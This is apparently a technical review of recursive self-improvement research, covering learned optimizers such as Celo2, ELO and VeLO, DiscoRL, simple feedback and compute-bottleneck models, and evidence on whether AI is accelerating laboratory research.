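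The meta-training tasks are four kinds of image classification with images of 8 × 8 pixels. To make the tasks more varied, Moudgil and colleagues multiply each network's starting parameters by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. On a 30-million-parameter language model, a simpler version of Celo2 reached a loss of 3.81 with this variation and 4.42 without it. Rescaling the output also helped, as the loss was 3.96 without it.

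Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in its meta-training, and reached a lower loss than both tuned AdamW and VeLO. On an image model trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any meta-training run, it matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

Most of Celo2's advantage over AdamW probably comes from orthogonalization, which people invented, rather than from the learned part. Moudgil and colleagues tested a version of Celo2 that differs from Muon only in orthogonalizing the output of f instead of ordinary momentum. On a 124-million-parameter model, the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, a gap so small that it could easily reverse in another run.

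Celo2 stores about five numbers for each model parameter, compared with Adam's three, and each training step takes about 1.3 times as long, mainly because of the orthogonalization. With h = 1.3, Celo2 saves time over Adam only if it needs fewer than 77% as many steps.

### ELO: practising the later stages

ELO, introduced by Huang and colleagues, changes the meta-training rather than the form of the rule. Ordinary meta-training starts every inner run from random parameters, so it uses much of its computation on early steps that the rule already handles well. ELO saves the state of a run at its lowest loss, just before progress stalls or the loss starts to rise, and starts 80% of new runs from a saved state. Continuing from one saved state to the next trains the rule on steps tens of thousands into a run without repeating the beginning each time.

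This alone made meta-training unstable, because the rule met difficult situations before it could handle easy ones. ELO therefore begins by having the rule imitate a hand-designed optimizer, the expert. The meta-loss is

(1 − α) × (difference from the expert's update) + α × (loss on the task)

and α rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training. By the end, only the task counts, so the rule can become better than its expert. Muon was the best expert for the Celo2 design. The first phase resembles distillation, with human knowledge about optimization entering through the expert.

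Meta-training a Celo2-type rule this way took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, compared with 5 hours and 11 minutes for the standard method. The new rule beat tuned AdamW on every task. On ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, it raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 76.4% and another's from 75.8% to 76.1%. It also reached a lower loss than Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion.

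### Recombining past gradients

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, take a different approach. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate periods: the latest step, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. Six averages cover up to 63 steps. For each group of at most 256 parameters, a network with 37,389 parameters of its own decides how much weight to give each average:

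θ ← θ − (α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α₆g₆)

The optimizer can therefore rely on the latest gradient in one situation and on a long average in another, while Adam always combines them in the same proportions. When the team replaced the optimizer's weights with equal ones partway through training a small image classifier, the loss rose sharply. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with 2,142 to 8,450 parameters.

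The main results compare the new optimizer with Adam at its default settings. The new optimizer reached a loss of 3.46 on a small BERT language model, against 3.78 for Adam, but on a small GPT model the losses were nearly equal, at 4.280 and 4.285. Tuning Adam lowered its losses to 3.64 on BERT and 4.270 on GPT, which narrowed the new optimizer's lead on BERT and put it slightly behind on GPT. On a larger BERT model with 110 million parameters, the new optimizer and default Adam tied at 7.41. The small BERT model had reached about 3.4 on similar data, which suggests that neither large run trained properly, so the tie is weak evidence of how the two optimizers compare at that size.

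For one image model, Choi and colleagues tried 17 combinations of settings for AdamW. The search took 7.52 GPU-hours, 8.6 times as long as meta-training their optimizer, so skipping one such search would save more GPU time than meta-training took. However, tuned AdamW reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for the learned optimizer and 25.4% for default Adam.

| Optimizer | Meta-training cost | Largest model tested | Result on that model |
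|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | About 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion parameters | Unstable, and worse than an untuned baseline |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than tuned AdamW |
| Celo2 design with ELO | 6.4 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than tuned AdamW, worse than Muon |
| Gradient history | 0.87 GPU-hours | 110 million | Tied with default Adam |

### From a billion parameters to the frontier

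Meta-training now takes so little compute that the learned rule could save as much in one modest training run. For a large developer, C is practically zero, and the remaining question is whether the rule saves anything on a large run.

Results at 1.3 billion parameters are only weak evidence about that. Huang and colleagues trained their largest model on about 10 billion tokens, while Arcee's Trinity model trained on 17 trillion, or 1,700 times as many. Muon also went from slightly behind at 124 million parameters to ahead at 1.3 billion, which is discouraging. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed optimizers do. They suggest combining ELO with scaling rules such as μP, and meta-training on larger tasks, which was beyond their budget.

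A developer also has to consider the risk of failure. Suppose a learned optimizer would cut the cost of a run by 5%, but might make the run diverge so late that all the computation is wasted. A failure rate of about 5% would cancel the expected saving. Hand-designed optimizers have a long record on large models, while no learned optimizer described here has successfully trained a model with more than 1.3 billion parameters.

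### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2025, learns a different part of the training step. In reinforcement learning, people normally decide how rewards should change an agent's policy and what else the agent should learn to predict. In DiscoRL, a separate network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for the agent to move toward. Meta-training adjusts this network so that agents following its targets earn more reward. An ordinary optimizer still updates the agent's parameters.

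The researchers discovered one version of the rule on 57 Atari games. Its average score on them, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 1. That was higher than the score of any earlier rule, including MuZero's. Because the rule was discovered on these games, its results on other games are better evidence that it is generally useful. It also beat leading methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the discovery.

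DiscoRL shows that a learned update rule can outperform the best hand-designed ones in reinforcement learning, where hand-designed rules are less settled than Adam is in pretraining. But the discovered rule did not run the search that produced it, so finding better rules did not speed up the search.

### A population that trains itself

In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used no hand-designed optimizers. They started with ten learned optimizers whose random parameters made them useless at first. These optimizers trained ordinary networks, such as small image classifiers and language models, and also replaced Adam in the outer loop, where they updated one another's parameters φ.

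A form of population-based training managed the group. About every three hours, it did the following.

1. It compared two randomly chosen optimizers on 100 tasks.
2. It kept the parameters of the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it.
3. With a probability of 50%, it assigned a different trainer from the population.
4. With a probability of 10%, it changed the number of inner steps between updates of φ to 200, 300, 400 or 800.

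The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or 120 million core-hours. At first the optimizers diverged or learned very slowly. After several days they were about as good as Adam with one fixed learning rate for every task. Progress then sped up. On the kinds of task the population had trained on, the best optimizers eventually outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task.

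The optimizers improved faster per day as outer training went on. Metz and colleagues attribute this to positive feedback, because an optimizer that is better at training networks is also better at training optimizers. This is plausible, since a random update rule makes almost no progress as a trainer. But learning curves often start slowly and then steepen even when the optimizer stays the same, so the steepening doesn't show how strong the feedback was. Researchers could measure it by having an early and a late member of the population train copies of the same optimizer. The published results also don't compare the population with one trained by Adam, so they don't show that self-training is faster than the usual method.

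Selection probably supplied most of the early progress. Ten random rules can't follow a gradient, but some of their changes will help by luck. If the effects of these changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, keeping the better of two gives an average gain of 0.56 standard deviations. Repeated selection can therefore produce a rule that works a little, and the optimizers can then begin to contribute. Selection also removes optimizers that their trainers have damaged.

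People had chosen the form of the optimizers, the tasks, the meta-loss, the gradient calculation and the selection rules, and these stayed fixed. The population could find better values for φ, but it couldn't add an input feature or switch to training on larger models. The outside measure of performance was also fixed, so recursive improvement could continue only until the optimizers had found the best rule that their form and tasks allowed.

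### Why the next step failed

VeLO was a much stronger optimizer than those in the 2021 population, and some of its meta-training tasks involved training other learned optimizers. In an appendix, Metz and colleagues report using VeLO to train successors.

VeLO did reasonably well in simple cases. When the successor only had to train one kind of small network, VeLO usually matched or beat Adam with a tuned learning rate, though it diverged in one case. Using VeLO in place of Adam in its own original meta-training was much harder. On a cluster of about 4,000 machines, the meta-loss fell at first, then diverged after about 500 steps. When the successor had the simpler design from 2020, VeLO kept improving it for the three days of the experiment. That successor matched Adam with a tuned learning rate on more than half of the test tasks. The team concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently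 out of reach".

Noise seems to be part of the reason. In a smaller test with the VeLO design, quadrupling the number of tasks averaged in each update made training much more stable, although VeLO still did worse than well-tuned Adam. Another likely reason is that VeLO's more complicated design made it a better optimizer but also harder to train. This kind of recursion can continue only if optimizers get better at training their successors faster than those successors get harder to train.

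The more recent projects returned to hand-designed optimizers in the outer loop, with AdamW in ELO and Adam in the work by Choi and colleagues. Because these projects use little compute, they would make self-training much easier to study. Researchers could meta-train two copies of the same rule, one with AdamW and one with an existing learned optimizer, in perhaps a dozen GPU-hours total. But when meta-training takes only a few hours, speeding it up saves little time, so a self-trained optimizer would be useful mainly if it found a better rule than AdamW does.

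## Do the gains from these methods feed into further gains?

A better optimizer, dataset or simulator may improve one model and then have no further effect. Liu and colleagues note that a gain in one round doesn't guarantee a gain in the next. Whether improvement fades, continues steadily or accelerates depends on how much each gain contributes to the one after it.

### A simple feedback model

Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a score that has no upper limit, and every later round adds a fraction k of what the previous round added. After n rounds the total gain is

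10 × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

If k is below 1, the total cannot exceed 10/(1 − k). With k = 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total levels off at 20, so feedback doubles the original gain. With k = 1, every round adds 10 points. With k = 1.2, the tenth round adds about 52 points, bringing the total to about 260.

If rounds also get shorter, progress can speed up even though the total gain stays limited. Suppose the first round gains 10 points in ten weeks, and each later round gains 80% as many points as the one before (k = 0.8) in half the time. The points gained per week then rise by 60% from round to round, but the total stays below 50 points, and all the rounds together take no more than 20 weeks.

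Published results give rough values of k. The first three rows come from Tan and colleagues, whose system changes its own training data, parameters and harness (the software through which a model acts). The last row comes from ECG-RSI, an electrocardiogram system that Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss.

| System | Gain in each round, in points | Approximate k |
|---|---|---|
| 35-billion-parameter model, revised improver | 10.9, 7.2, …, 1.4 in the fifth round | 0.6 |
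| The same model, original improver | 10.9, 4.9, …, 0.7 in the fifth round | 0.5 |
| Six frontier models, harness changes only | 7.3, 2.8, 1.2 | 0.4 |
| ECG-RSI, on seven outside benchmarks | 13.1, 3.0, 0.4 | 0.2 |

All four values are well below 1, but benchmarks have a maximum score, so gains must eventually shrink even if the improver gets better. The six frontier models averaged 80.0 before the first round and 91.3 after the third, leaving less than nine points to gain. For the two models with the lowest starting scores, the second-round gain was 43% and 63% of the first, compared with 26% to 39% for the other four.

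### What raises or lowers k

For generated data, k depends on how much better the improved model's data is. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, a much larger rewriter closed at most 22% of the gap between a small and a large student when the training mixture was well chosen. If repeated rounds behaved the same way, this route alone would have a k of roughly 0.2. New outside documents could raise k, and a loss of variety would lower it. The feedback can also be negative. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe DataFoundry, a system that improves how models prepare data. Its score on finance tasks fell from 66.1 to 58.3 in the third round.

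With automatic labels, further gains depend on whether a model that gets better at a task also gets better at judging it. Wu and Raghunathan found little such effect in mathematics. But in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), Lee, Xu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model only on its own attempts at research tasks, and its judgments improved too. Their agreement with the judgments of stronger outside models rose from 73% before training to 91% after one round, but only to 93% after two.

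A better policy can raise k for a simulator by reaching new situations, where the recorded outcomes give the simulator new training data. The need for real attempts limits this gain, especially with robots. Longer tasks also limit it, because keeping the same worst-case guarantee over a horizon ten times longer requires the world model's error to be about 100 times smaller.

An optimizer that halves the compute needed for training reduces the compute for all later runs, including those that produce its successor. But this is a one-time saving, and halving the compute again requires another improvement of the same size. VeLO's failure to train its own successor shows that a better optimizer can be harder to improve.

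The routes can also strengthen one another. If generated data, labels and cheaper training each returned 0.3 of the previous gain and their effects added up, k would be 0.9. A fourth route returning 0.2 would raise k to 1.1, enough to sustain improvement, although none of the four could do so alone.

### The work that remains

Speeding up one part of a project has a limited effect on the whole. If that part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the project becomes faster by a factor of

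1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If training runs take 40% of a project's time, halving their duration speeds up the project by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.2), or 1.25. Training then takes only a quarter of the shorter project, so halving it again speeds up the project by a further factor of just 1.14. Even instant training would make the original project only 1.67 times as fast.

Small savings shrink further. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which would speed up this project by about 0.4%.

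The formula assumes that the team does the same work as before. A team with cheaper training might instead run twice as many experiments and produce a better model in the same time. How much that helps depends on how well more experiments can make up for a shortage of something else, such as people to interpret them. This question is central to the dispute over whether AI research could accelerate.

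### How often researchers test for recursion

Chen, Zhu and Zheng collected papers posted up to 17 October 2026 whose titles or abstracts mention recursive self-improvement. They found 173, including 106 posted since the beginning of September. In 114 of the 173, researchers ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and in 90 they called their own loop recursive self-improvement.

| What the 90 studies reported | Share |
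|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used during development | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
| A comparison with another method at a matched budget | 37% |
| At least two complete runs of the loop, each with an outside test | 22% |

The true figures may be worse. An AI assistant classified most of the papers. A person independently classified a random sample, and a third reader settled the disagreements. Of the 22 self-described recursive studies in that sample, only 45% used tasks unaffected by selection, and 14% tested repeated runs. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few studies.

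Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed that their improver had become better. Of these, 23 reported a related comparison, and the proposed method won in 22. But only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. Another three used the same starting point but did not state that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed fixed. This shows whether allowing changes helps over a whole run, but not whether the later improver is better than the earlier one. Nine made other comparisons, and three made none.

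A missing test doesn't mean that the improver failed to improve. It means that readers can't tell.

### What the four comparisons found

| Study | What differed between the improvers | Result for the later improver |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* | The program that calls the language model | Better with GPT-4, worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral |
| Tan and colleagues | The policies for choosing and making changes | Added 7.2 points, against 4.9 |
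| Yuan and colleagues | Written instructions for revising a drawing guide | Produced a guide that was 9.9 points more accurate |
| Lee and colleagues | The model's parameters | Won 64% of comparisons |

STOP's main test was a puzzle in which a hidden subset of bits determines each string's label, and some of the labels are wrong. With GPT-4, performance rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement. One of the better improvers from these rounds also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. The score on random logic formulas rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on an assignment problem only from 20.6% to 22.1%. The failures with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral suggest that a model must already be fairly capable before its changes to an improver help.

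Tan and colleagues' revised improver was better on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Its advantage didn't grow from round to round, but it accumulated. After five rounds, the branch with the revised improver had gained 26.2 points in total, and the other branch had gained 20.7.

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Sivia*, studied a system that draws overview figures for scientific papers. The system follows a written guide, and an updater edits the guide in response to criticism. The team gave the original and learned updaters the same guide and criticism, then tested the edited guides on 48 new papers, measuring accuracy as the share of required relationships that the figure showed correctly. The result comes from a single two-round learning history, and people wrote the criticism and decided which edits to keep. The learned updater had also developed during the run that produced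 this criticism, so it might do less well with unfamiliar feedback.

In the system by Lee and colleagues, one model writes a plan for dividing a research task among copies of itself, carries it out and judges the results. It then trains on its best attempts. The trained version won 80% of comparisons with the untrained version when each carried out its own plans, but this could reflect better execution as well as better planning. To test planning alone, the team had the untrained model carry out both versions' plans.

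This is the only one of the four comparisons in which training on generated data produced the better improver. But eight of the 12 tasks were also a source of the training data, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity with those tasks. GPT-5.5, one of the two outside judges, also wrote the tasks.

Lee and colleagues also report gains that seem to grow. On three test tasks, the first trained version won 53.9% of judgments against the original model, and the second won 60.8% against the first. Three tasks are too few to establish a k above 1. Scores also didn't improve on two software benchmarks that check answers by running tests.

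None of the four studies compared improvers that differed in their pretraining text, world model or learned optimizer. They show that an improver can get better, mostly through changes to instructions and programs, but they provide little evidence about k for the other three routes.

### Can software progress accelerate on fixed hardware?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that fully automating AI research could cause one. Davidson and Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, model how it might unfold. Their model depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to software research, the diminishing returns from adding parallel researchers, and how far software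 is from its limits.

The returns, r, can be understood as the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all research done so far. In a simple version, let E be the accumulated research and S the efficiency of the software. Then

S = Eʳ

and if AI does all the research, E grows at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, every doubling takes 11% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.8, every doubling takes 19% longer. The threshold is r = 1, just as it is for k.

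The main objection is that research also needs computing power for experiments. A million automated researchers can't test a million ideas if the hardware can run only a thousand experiments. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing power C and research labor L are equally important at the start, research output is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

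At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = √(CL). The table shows how much output grows if labor increases while computing power stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and a shortage of computing power eventually stops progress. That limit may be far away, depending on the elasticity. It is 16 times the original output at 0.8, but only twice the original output at 0.5. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for fixed hardware.

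Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model implies that computing power and labor are substitutes. A second model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, implies that computing power and labor are complements. The result depends on what counts as an experiment. If a laboratory's computing power grows tenfold but a realistic experiment also needs ten times as much, the laboratory can run no more experiments than before. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to settle which model is right, and they come from a period when people did most of the research.

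Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. As software improves, the same chips could therefore run more experiments and finish them faster. Better training data and optimizers would contribute directly to these efficiency gains. The reply is weaker if developers learn little from small experiments and use all the compute they save to run larger ones.

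Better algorithms can help produce further algorithms, either directly or by making AI systems more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes several possible shortages that could weaken this feedback: human labor, data, and computing power for experiments, training or running AI researchers. Generated text and world models might ease the data shortage, but they use more computing power.

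*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents another model, which separates efficiency gains from capability gains. Efficiency gains let AI do more research with the same computing power, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must do 20% of the work on a fixed project, even infinitely fast AI can make it only five times as fast. Reducing their share to 10% raises the limit to ten times. An optimizer that only reduces the computing power needed for training helps mainly with efficiency, while practice problems that teach a model a new research skill can increase capability. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it doesn't resolve the main objection.

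### Research speed at the laboratories

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

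A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors, which doesn't require that help to grow with each generation.

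The two statements are compatible. If each new generation takes 30% more research than the last, and AI assistance raises research output by 30%, progress stays steady even though AI contributes a great deal. The statements are also about different things, since more frequent releases don't necessarily mean more improvement per year. But the October report includes a measured trend, while the November statement is one executive's judgment about causes.

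*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence about one research skill. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled about every three months across models.

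This matters for the dispute over computing power because better choices of experiments can partly replace additional hardware. A laboratory with the same advantage in all its work would need about 43% as much computing power to get the same experimental results. If waiting for experiments took 40% of a project's time, and that wait fell in proportion to the computing power needed, the project would be about 1.3 times as fast. But eight tasks may not represent a laboratory's work, and the largest experiments could still be necessary. The rapid doubling isn't evidence of recursion, because people and additional computing power also helped improve each new model.

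### Training methods or AI-written code?

A laboratory can speed up its research with AI-written code even if it uses no generated data, automatic labels, world models or learned optimizers. Google's figures on code are therefore little evidence about those four methods. *TasteVal* keeps the coding agent fixed so that differences in coding ability do not affect the results, but it measures the choice of experiments, not the effect of any of the four methods.

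Tan and colleagues come closest to separating the sources of improvement. They gave each kind of change the same total budget and measured the average gain on four benchmarks after one round.

| What the system could change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Generated data | 2.8 |
| Model parameters | 3.9 |
| Harness | 6.6 |
| All three, in an order chosen by the system | 10.9 |

The harness changes, which included new instructions, tools and stored experience, helped more than generated data or further training. The six frontier models improved without any change to their parameters. The largest single source of improvement in these experiments was therefore not one of the four training methods, although combining harness changes, generated data and further training worked best.

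The answer might be different for pretraining, because generated text can affect everything a model learns. But neither of Google's statements compares models trained with and without such text.
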